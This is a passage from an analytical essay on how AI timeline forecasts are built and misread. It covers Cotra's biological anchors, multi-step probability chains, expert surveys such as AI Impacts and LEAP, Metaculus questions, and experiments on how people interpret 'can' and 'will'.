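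To estimate R, she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. There is no single right way to count this, so she spread her credence over six ways, known as biological anchors. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ of them. Epoch AI gives these weights and typical values:

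| What the estimate is based on | Computation needed (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| A program with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
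| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these suggests | – | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. Short horizons run from a second to about 17 minutes, medium ones up to about 12 days, and long ones up to about 32 years. Cotra called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

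For A(t), she extended existing trends. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. These inputs gave a probability of about 8% that enough computation would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

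The probability that developers can afford the computation can differ from the probability that transformative AI exists. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* quotes Cotra on why. In the short term, the model should overestimate the probability of transformative AI, because developers would also need data, reliability tests and regulatory approval, and may not have time to arrange these within a few years. In the long term, it should underestimate the probability, because researchers would probably have found some entirely different path by then. Cotra's examples were 2025 and 2075, and Hadshar applies the point to 2030 and 2100.

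A formula makes both errors visible:

P(built by T) = P(affordable by T) × P(built, given affordable) + P(not affordable by T) × P(built another way, given not affordable).

This example uses Cotra's probabilities that developers can afford the computation, but the other numbers are invented. For 2030, if developers who can afford the computation have a 50% chance of finishing in time, and other paths have a 1% chance when they can't afford it, the result is 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.92 × 0.01, or about 5% instead of 8%. For 2100, with 95% and 40%, it is 0.78 × 0.95 + 0.22 × 0.4, or about 83% instead of 78%. The errors cancel somewhere in between. For 2050, with 85% and 13%, the result is 47%, the same as Cotra's probability of affordability.

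Cotra didn't know which error would be larger between 10 and 50 years ahead, so for those years she was willing to use the curve as a rough forecast of transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky likewise told readers of his blog, Cold Takes, that they could "roughly" read the curve as the probability that somebody develops transformative AI by a given year. A forecast of when transformative AI would be feasible thus became a forecast of when it would be developed, and the reasons for caution were easy to lose. Karnofsky defended a more modest use of the model in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

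### How Cotra's inputs have fared

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, compares Cotra's inputs with what had happened since. It credits her with seeing that progress would come from ever larger amounts of computation, and her forecasts of spending and prices were also close. Her serious mistake was to expect better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when they made it about three times as efficient. Effective computing power, which combines the amount of computation with how well developers use it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had assumed. A ten-billion-fold increase takes 18 years at the slower rate and less than ten at the faster one.

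Cotra relied mainly on one paper about image recognition for this input, and she warned readers that she had spent less time on it than on any of her other main inputs. In 2023, Davidson published a successor to her model that also accounted for AI speeding up AI research. When John Crox put newer growth figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

Alexander concludes that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". This conclusion rests on newer forecasts, since 2050 is still 24 years away and AGI could still arrive late. The model's growth rates can already be checked, and they were clearly wrong.

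Cotra's model does not include her doubts about algorithmic progress. Her estimates of R run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, but she used single growth rates for price trends and algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised this well before the figures came in, arguing that if such rates are uncertain, they should have their own distributions. In the resources table from earlier in the report, using single rates would amount to keeping all the rows but only one column.

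The model's result depends heavily on those columns. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that included superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar reports that replacing some of Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' median forecasts, while keeping her estimates of R, lowers the probability that enough computation is affordable by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%. The superforecasters expected slower growth than Cotra did, so their forecasts were even further than hers from the growth that followed.

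A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's answer in advance. The reader suggested that if she had got algorithmic progress right, another input would have changed to keep the result respectable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to do this, since only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed. The reader pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she made about five changes, none of which was simply to raise the rate of algorithmic progress.

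That argument may be impossible to settle. But working backwards from the answer isn't necessarily dishonest, and Davidson says openly that he sometimes did it. Forecasters whose inputs imply an absurd forecast have a reason to doubt the inputs. If they adjust the inputs to fit, though, the model's output partly repeats what they already believed, so it shouldn't count as independent support for that belief.

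### Steps that all have to happen

Carlsmith's 65% is the probability that by 2070 it will be "possible and financially feasible" to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation. Like Cotra's curve, it is about what people could afford to build. Carlsmith considers in the next step whether they will have strong incentives to do so. Quoting 65% as the probability that such systems will exist by 2070 assumes that people will build them if they can afford to.

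Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast something much more demanding, AI that does most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. For each of ten steps, they estimated the probability of success if all the earlier steps succeed. The second column below lists these estimates, with the last five steps combined. The third column, calculated from the second, gives the probability that each step is the first on the list to fail.

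| Step | Probability, given earlier steps | First step to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 40% |
| AIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 36% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 20.2% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 1.5% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.2% |
| No derailment by regulation (70%), AI-caused delay (90%), war (70%), pandemic (90%) or depression (95%) | 38% | 0.7% |
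| All ten steps succeed | – | 0.4% |

Ruling out all five derailments, which include war and regulation, would raise the estimate only from 0.4% to 1.1%. The estimates imply a 96% chance that at least one of the first three steps fails. A reader who finds 0.4% far too low therefore has most reason to question those three, especially the 16% for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based that figure on their estimate that the brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations a second, and on their expectation that hardware would become at most about 100 times more efficient within 15 years.

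Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps gives the probability that all of them succeed only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, which is easy to get wrong when the steps are correlated. Suppose each step has a 60% probability when considered alone. If the steps are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. If they all depend on one hidden fact, such as whether AI is fairly easy, they succeed or fail together and the probability is 60%. Someone who estimates each step on its own and then multiplies will get 0.6% even when the right answer is 60%.

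Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this objection and replied that some of their estimates differ a good deal from the unconditional ones. They assume, for example, that a world on the way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than people do today. They lower other estimates because such a world would also face more risk of war and restrictive regulation. They took conditioning seriously but may not have done enough of it. If someone has already invented the algorithms, AI probably turned out to be easier than many people feared, which should raise the probabilities of the second and third steps as well.

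The list may also include a step that isn't always necessary. Suppose there is an even chance that AIs don't need to learn faster than humans, because one could learn a job slowly and thousands could copy the result. The second step then has a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, and the total rises from 0.4% to 0.7%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that they chose generic steps that don't depend on a particular technology. But their one firm commitment is that transformative AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on ordinary semiconductor chips, which covers hardware better than learning.

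The contest's judges gave probabilities between about 10% and 45%, but they may have had a different event in mind than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did. The contest's definition was AI that "can quickly and affordably be trained" to do nearly all valuable tasks, which sounds like feasibility. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took it to require systems already at work on a large scale. Removing their steps about robots and mass production, with the other figures unchanged, raises their estimate from 0.4% to only 1.4%, so the definition explains little of the disagreement. They also think AGI is possible, and likely in the long run, and Sanders was working on it at OpenAI. We won't know for years whether 0.4% was too low.

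### How the list of cases sets the starting guess

The principle of indifference gives every case on a list the same probability when we know nothing about the question. The probabilities then depend on how we list the cases. In the earlier example, splitting "someone builds AGI by 2040" by country raised its probability from 1/2 to 3/4. A forecasting model can have the same problem, and it can be hard to notice.

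Laplace's rule spreads probability evenly over the possible chances of success in each trial. With one-year trials, it gives a 91% probability of AGI within the first ten years of research. Davidson points out that two-year trials lower this to 83% and one-month trials raise it to 99%. The three answers rest on the same facts about AI and differ only in the trial length the forecaster chose.

He solves this by fixing the probability of success over a whole period and deriving the first-trial probability from it. If the forecaster gives the first 20 years a 10% chance of success, yearly trials require a first-trial probability of 1/181, since the probability of 20 failures in a row is then 180/200, or 90%. Monthly trials require a first-trial probability of 1/2161, which makes the probability of 240 failures in a row 2160/2400, also 90%. For the first ten years, the yearly version gives a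 10/190 chance of success and the monthly version gives 120/2280, which is the same probability, about 5.3%.

The forecast no longer depends on the length of a trial, but it does depend on that 10%, which can't be derived from a rule of indifference. Davidson came to distrust priors based on simplicity or symmetry, and he recommends basing them on past cases where possible. That still leaves some arbitrary choices. Counting researchers' work instead of years doubled his forecast, and this is more than a change of units because the two grow at different rates.

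Lists of steps carry a similar risk. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count ten steps in their summary and "approximately seven" in their introduction, where they group some together. Someone with no opinion about the steps who gave each a 50% probability would get 0.1% from the list of ten and 0.8% from the list of seven. Listing more alternatives raises the probability instead. If there are ten independent routes to AGI and each has a 10% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 65%. Psychologists have found in experiments that people's estimates also depend on how the cases are divided for them.

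Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The ten probabilities would need a geometric mean of about 79% to produce a total of 10%. Theirs have a geometric mean of 58%, which gives 0.4%. That estimate could still be right, because some goals do require many unlikely things, but the same forecaster should check the total against another way of dividing the question.

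Requiring more steps can raise a forecast. Davidson also modeled AGI as several separate goals, all of which researchers must reach. He kept the probability of AGI within the first 100 years the same, so adding goals could only change when it was likely to arrive. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 in the original version, the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one goal to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Needing several successes makes AGI very unlikely in the early years, so more of the fixed total falls in the later ones. He assumed that at least one goal was still unmet in 2020 but made no assumption about how many.

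### Probability placed on "never"

People often want a single date from a model, but the mean can't provide one if the forecaster gives any probability to AGI never arriving. To find a mean date, you multiply each date by its probability and add up the results. "Never" has no date, so the mean is undefined. If you treat "never" as infinitely far away, the mean is infinite, even if the probability of "never" is only one in a million.

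"Never" covers futures in which AGI is impossible and all those in which people could build it but don't, for instance because a ban lasts. Davidson set aside 10% for impossibility alone. Apart from that 10%, his model makes AGI certain eventually, provided that research keeps growing without limit.

Even then the mean wait can be infinite. If a model treats AGI as certainly possible and uses a first-trial probability of 1/300, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years of 1956, so the median date is 2255. The probability that it still hasn't arrived then falls very slowly, to one in eleven after 2,990 years and about 1% after 29,900. As a result, the average wait calculated up to some horizon grows without limit, eventually by nearly 700 years for every tenfold extension of the horizon.

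Forecasters therefore usually quote a median, the date by which the probability reaches 50%. Cotra's was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In Davidson's combined forecast, the probability of AGI by 2100 is 20%, so the median is later than that. A median date exists only if "never" has less than half the probability.

The other common choice is a mean or median conditional on arrival, which leaves out the cases where AGI never comes. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to AGI arriving in 2030, 20% to 2040, 20% to 2060 and 40% to never. The mean date is infinite or undefined. The median is 2060, because the cumulative probability first passes 50% then. If AGI does arrive, each of the three dates has a probability of one third, so the conditional median is 2040 and the conditional mean is about 2043.

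Now the forecaster is persuaded by a good argument that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2040, it never will. The 20% for 2060 moves to "never", which now has 60%. The forecaster has become more doubtful about AGI, yet the conditional mean moves from 2043 to 2035. A journalist could report that the expert now expects AGI eight years sooner. The forecaster can prevent this by stating both the 40% probability that AGI ever arrives and the average date of 2035 if it does.

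## What surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms asked

Experts usually give only the numbers they are asked for. Most surveys ask when advanced AI will arrive but not whether it will. Some ask what people could build, and readers take the answers as predictions of what people will build. It helps to check the exact wording of each question before comparing results.

### Every task and every occupation

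The 50% probability of HLMI by 2047 comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the survey that Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal during the previous year.

Grace and colleagues also asked about the "full automation of labor". They called an occupation fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation arrives when "for any occupation, machines could be built" that meet this standard. As with HLMI, they asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined answers gave full automation a 50% probability by 2116, which is 69 years later than for HLMI.

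This is strange because occupations consist of tasks. If machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, full automation by 2047 should be at least as likely as HLMI by then. The gap is stranger still because full automation requires only that someone could build the machines. Grace and colleagues often asked different random groups different versions of a question, so the gap doesn't show that any one researcher was inconsistent. But random groups of this size should have similar opinions on average, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers differ.

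The survey asked respondents to consider whether machines could be built, not whether employers would use them. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, nevertheless describe full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". That requirement would explain the gap, because employers might take decades to adopt machines that already exist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, read the result similarly and wondered whether respondents expected people to have such AI and "effectively sit on that for several generations". Some respondents may have ignored the instruction and imagined adoption anyway. If so, RAND's description would fit what they had in mind, but nobody can tell how many did this.

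According to the headline of Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, researchers have predicted the year in which AI will take control. The survey was about technical capabilities and made no such prediction, as the article itself explains.

Another possible explanation is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume undisrupted science, but this probably explains little. The survey gave HLMI a 10% probability by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so a respondent between those figures might give it 30% by 2037 if science continues undisrupted. If HLMI brings full automation with it, this respondent's probability of full automation by 2037 must be at least 0.3 times their probability that science continues undisrupted. For the result to be as low as the survey's figure of 10%, they would have to think a major disruption of science by 2037 at least twice as likely as not.

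The order of the questions may matter more. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable and estimated a date for it too. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who has only read the words "every task".

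The gap has appeared in every round of the survey. AI Impacts, a research project, ran the first in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers replied, 21% of those contacted. AI Impacts published the fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% for every task (HLMI) | 50% for every occupation | Gap |
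|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Researchers gave the newest forecasts in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. AI Impacts had sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied. It warned that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it found its names. Even so, the expected wait for HLMI clearly fell, from 24 years in October 2023 to 18 in December 2024.

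Some surveys use the term HLMI but define it too differently to belong in this table. The 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked its main group of respondents about machines that can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines could meet this definition even if people were still needed for nearly a tenth of those tasks and the machines were no cheaper than human workers.

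### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% probability. They asked the other half for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In theory this should make no difference, because a person's forecast is a curve that rises over time, and respondents give three points on it either way.

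Whether people were asked for years or for probabilities made a large difference. Those who gave years reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after 17 years, and those who gave probabilities reached it after 34. The effect went in the same direction in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers, and a survey with only one version of the question could have put HLMI near 2040 or near 2057, even if respondents' views about AI were the same.

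Asking for years instead of probabilities doesn't always change the forecast. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI systems will be able to experience the world from a point of view of their own. Some respondents gave probabilities for set years, and others gave years for set probabilities. The paper fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the two versions. The raw answers agree less closely. Researchers who gave probabilities put the chance by 2100 at a median of 70%, while 2100 was the median date for reaching 90% among those who gave years.

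One likely reason is that the people who gave years couldn't answer "never". Suppose you think there is a 30% probability that no AI system will ever have experiences. Your probability that one will have them by a given year then can't exceed 70%, so if you were asked for the year in which it reaches 90%, you would have to make one up. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the dates too early. They also asked directly for the probability that AI will never have such experiences. The median answer among the researchers surveyed was 10%, and the mean was 29%.

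The HLMI survey excludes "never" at a later stage, in the calculation. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, and all curves of this type eventually rise to 100%. A respondent might give HLMI 20% within ten years, 35% within twenty and 50% within fifty, but think the probability will never exceed 55% because HLMI may well be impossible. The fitted curve would pass near those three points and then keep rising past 55%. This may not affect the date of 2047 much, but it means that nobody can use the combined curve to find out how confident AI researchers are that HLMI is achievable at all.

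They then averaged the curves, and the average reaches 50% in 2047. Sarma and colleagues say that the survey "puts the median at 2047", but the researchers need not be evenly split between earlier and later dates. If three researchers give HLMI by 2047 probabilities of 90%, 30% and 30%, the average is 50%, although two of the three think it unlikely by then. The fairly narrow band around the average in the paper's graph shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. Individual forecasts are spread far more widely, and the band is narrower than in 2022 only because more people took part.

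### A panel that decides whether AGI exists

The Forecasting Research Institute, which held the 2022 tournament, now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It puts questions to more than 300 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI in two parts:

- What is the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists?
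- If that happens, in which year will it happen?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 80% and 2050 from experts, and 80% and 2047 from superforecasters.

The definition of AGI required a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the announcement describes the target differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. Someone who had that target in mind would presumably give a later date.

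The two-part question separates the probability of arrival from the date of arrival, which the HLMI survey doesn't do. Unfortunately the institute joined them again in its own heading, which gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". A reader would take this to mean that AGI has a 50% probability by 2050. For a person who gave both of the median answers, the figure is

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, given before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

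Assuming it happens before 2100, the experts also put a 25% probability on 2039 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Someone who gives an 80% chance that it happens before 2100 would then put 20% on 2039 or earlier and 60% on 2065 or earlier. Their overall probability would reach 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which is in about 2057 if the conditional probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

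The remaining 20% includes futures without AGI, futures in which a developer builds it but doesn't sell it, and futures in which companies sell it while the panellists still disagree about whether it qualifies as AGI.

### Why group medians don't multiply

It is tempting to conclude that the panel as a whole gives AGI a 40% probability by 2050. But 80% and 2050 are medians of two separate lists of answers, and they may come from different people. Here is an invented panel of three:

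| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| David | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Elena | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The medians in the first two columns are the same as LEAP's, and they multiply to 40%. The median in the last column is 20%, and none of the three values in that column is close to 40%. With other invented answers that keep the first two medians, the median probability by 2050 could be almost anything between 0% and 50%. It can't be higher than 50%, because at least half of the panel gives 50% or less in the second column, and multiplying by another probability can't raise that. The institute could easily find the true figure by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

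Medians can also break the rules of probability. Suppose three people spread their confidence over slow, moderate and rapid progress. The first gives 70%, 20% and 10%, the second 10%, 70% and 20%, and the third 20%, 10% and 70%. Each person's figures add up to 100%, but the median for every scenario is 20%, so the medians add up to 60%. Anyone who held all three medians as credences would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

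Means avoid this problem, since the mean for each scenario is 33.3%. The difference can matter, as in the survey on subjective experience. The researchers' median was 70% for "by 2100" and 10% for "never", which seems to leave 20% for AI systems first having experiences after 2100. The means were about 61% and 29%, which leaves about 10%. Only the subtraction using means is valid, and it is approximate because only about half of the researchers got the version that asked about 2100.

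Even so, a panel's mean forecast may not match any panellist's opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that individual experts' uncertainty and disagreement between experts each make up about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the uncertainty in a probability p can be measured as p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. If half of a panel says 15% and the other half says 85%, the mean is 50%, with an uncertainty of 0.25. Each panellist's own uncertainty is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, and the remaining 0.12 or so comes from the disagreement between them.

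Nobody on that panel thinks the question is a toss-up. The answers to a real LEAP question come close to this pattern. The median expert gave a 60% probability that by 2040 AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. But *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of LEAP, reports that the top quarter of experts gave 81% or more and the bottom quarter gave about 30% or less.

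A reader who has no reason to trust one expert over another might reasonably adopt the mean of their estimates. That mean is then the reader's own credence, which the reader needs a reason to hold, and it shouldn't be presented as something the experts believe.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days and weeks. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as "best matching the general level of AI progress".

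The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard objected in a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, and extended the post several times over the following weeks.

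Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario describes "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Respondents who expected much less progress had no option that matched their view. A LEAP researcher replied that they could still choose the slow scenario as the closest of the three, and that other questions in the survey allowed for very low expectations. Some panellists had instead complained that the slow scenario had already come true.

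The reply is fair, but it also means that the 28% includes futures in which AI falls far short of the slow scenario, so the figure isn't the probability that AI will get that far. The researcher agreed that the results needed the words "best matching".

Bouchard also suspected that calling this scenario "slow" had raised people's answers. To show that wording can have huge effects, Bouchard cited a survey that the institute published in 2023. When people gave the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as one chance in some number, after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The LEAP researcher replied that this is a special difficulty with very small probabilities. That seems right for an effect this large, but the HLMI survey shows that wording can also change more ordinary forecasts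 a lot.

Bouchard later added a more basic objection, that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. If a model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, it doesn't follow that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The chance could easily be 90%. A little algebra shows what a LEAP answer can hide. Let q be a panellist's probability that progress really is rapid, let a be the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it is, and let b be the share that would choose it anyway if it isn't. Then

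expected share = q × a + (1 − q) × b.

If the panel always judges unanimously and correctly, a is 1, b is 0 and the expected share equals q. Otherwise the two differ. A panellist who gives rapid progress a 10% probability, and expects 59% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 19% to report it if it doesn't, should answer 0.1 × 0.59 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 23%. Someone who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but expects 23% of the panel to say it was, should also answer 23%.

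It isn't clear that the answer should be an expected share. Bouchard imagined someone who gives a 51% probability to changes so dramatic that every panellist would choose "rapid", and 49% to no real progress. Whether this person should answer 51% or 100% depends on how the institute scores predictions, so someone who doesn't know the scoring rule can only guess. The best answer is 51% if the institute penalises the squared distance between the prediction and the result, and 100% if it penalises the distance itself.

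titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, took up the argument and added that many respondents had probably misunderstood such a long and complicated question. Some of them may simply have given their own probability of each scenario. If so, the average of 23% mixes answers to two different questions, and there is no way to separate them afterwards.

The institute changed the text of *Introducing LEAP*, which now says that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The LEAP team maintained that the problem doesn't affect the main findings. It said it had asked experts to predict the panel's votes because the institute can count those in 2030 and reward accurate forecasts, whereas nobody can look up whether progress was "rapid". titotal proposed asking directly for the probability of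 each scenario and adding separate questions that the institute can score. That design seems better because it would show how far people's expectations about AI differ from their expectations about the panel.

The 2026 question about AGI also relies on the panel's verdict, but it doesn't have this flaw, because the answer is the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree. The event being forecast is still a change in people's opinions.

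### When a forecast counts as correct

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". In July 2026, the median answer from about 1,900 forecasters was October 2032. A separate question about "weakly general" AI, which has an easier test, had a median of August 2028.

This is an occurrence forecast, and a stricter one than most. A system has to exist before a developer can announce it, and it has to be achievable before it can exist. So for the same system,

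P(announced by T) ≤ P(built by T) ≤ P(achievable by T).

The date for an announcement should therefore be the latest of the three. Yet the Metaculus median comes almost ten years before AI Impacts' feasibility date of 2042. The difference between "could" and "will" can't explain this, because it should make the Metaculus date later. Other possible explanations include easier criteria, a different group of forecasters, or what people learned between December 2024 and July 2026. Forecasts on Metaculus have also moved much faster. Sarma and colleagues report that its estimates fell from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even for a version of AGI that includes tests of robotics.

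The purest feasibility question comes from Grace and colleagues, who also asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a website that processes payments. They called a task feasible if a lab with as many resources as any could get an AI to do it in under a year, and told respondents to ignore whether a lab would want to. This says who could do it and with what resources, which the HLMI question leaves open. Suppose that someone asked about AGI under this rule, and that a system passes every technical test under all three rules. Whether the forecast event has happened then depends on what people have done with it:

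| Situation | Feasible for a leading lab | Metaculus | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab could build it within a year, but none has | Yes | No | No |
| A lab has built and tested it in secret | Yes | No | No |
| A lab has announced it but doesn't sell it | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is on sale, but most panellists deny that it is AGI | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is on sale, and most panellists agree that it is AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

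Someone could give a 95% probability to the event in the first column, 70% to the second and 50% to the third, all for the same year, without contradicting themselves.

### Doubts about a method

Surveys can also ask how AGI might come about. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed AI experts, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People sometimes quote this as if three quarters of experts doubted that AGI is achievable. The question was about one method. Someone who gives scaling a 20% probability of being enough, and thinks that some other method would work in 85% of the remaining cases, should be

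0.2 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 88%

confident that AGI is achievable, and would still belong to the 76%.

In a small survey from October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI about both matters. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained to do. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough and 3.9% said it can't be achieved.

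People can think that AGI needs a breakthrough and still expect it soon. In the same survey, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Together they make up 68 of the 103 respondents, while 54 said that AGI needs a breakthrough. The two groups add up to 122, so at least 19 people must belong to both. They expect the breakthrough within five years, unless some of them think that AGI already exists and still needs one. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% think superintelligence needs a breakthrough, under a heading about whether superintelligence is "still out of reach", but the figure doesn't show whether it is.

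The survey had only 103 respondents, so its exact percentages are not very reliable. The 3.9% is the share of respondents (four of 103) who ticked "cannot be achieved", not the probability that AGI is impossible, and a larger survey would not change that. If all 103 had been 90% confident that AGI is achievable, probably none of them would have ticked that option, and the result would have been 0% even though each had a 10% doubt.

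## Experiments on how people use could, will and percentages

Readers may misunderstand a survey result even when the question is clear and everyone answers honestly. Psychologists have studied such misunderstandings for decades, but mostly by asking people about batteries, rain and rising seas rather than AI, so any conclusions about AGI are inferences from their results.

### What can happen and what will happen

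In a lecture on his research into the language of probability, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen (2025) recalls describing to a class of students a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one prize of $1,000. He asked them to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win ...", and 80% wrote $1,000. He then gave them "it is almost impossible to win ...", and they wrote $1,000 again. Both sentences are true for someone with one ticket, who has a 0.1% chance of the top prize.

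Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, found a similar pattern with outcomes that vary in size. In four experiments, people saw how much a product varied and wrote natural sentences about it using "can" or "will". If laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5 hours. In a fifth experiment, on how people interpret the words, they sometimes took "will" to mean certain but more often only probable. They also thought that what "can" happen was probable, although speakers mostly use "can" for extreme outcomes that are quite unlikely.

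*It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018) reports five experiments in which people saw projections of future warming and sea levels. People used "can" for the highest values, however improbable those were, yet believed that outcomes described with "can" were substantially likely. The result held in Norwegian and English, and also for "could", "may" and "possible".

*How much will the sea level rise?*, by Juanchich and Sirota, compared how often an outcome appeared in the projections with how likely people thought it was. Participants chose a rise in sea level to complete a prediction, such as "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise ... inches", and then judged how likely that rise was. Across four experiments, 59% of the predictions that expressed likelihood in words rather than numbers named an extreme outcome. Participants' beliefs about climate change did not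 predict who would do this. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, by Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), reports that participants called a 45 cm rise "possible" when it appeared in 10% of the projections, and then gave it a 50% chance of happening.

If people understand forecasts of AI in the same way, an accurate headline could mislead them badly. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% probability by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A journalist could truthfully write that machines "could" outperform people at every task by 2027. A reader who takes "could" to mean an even chance would then expect that even chance 20 years earlier than the researchers did.

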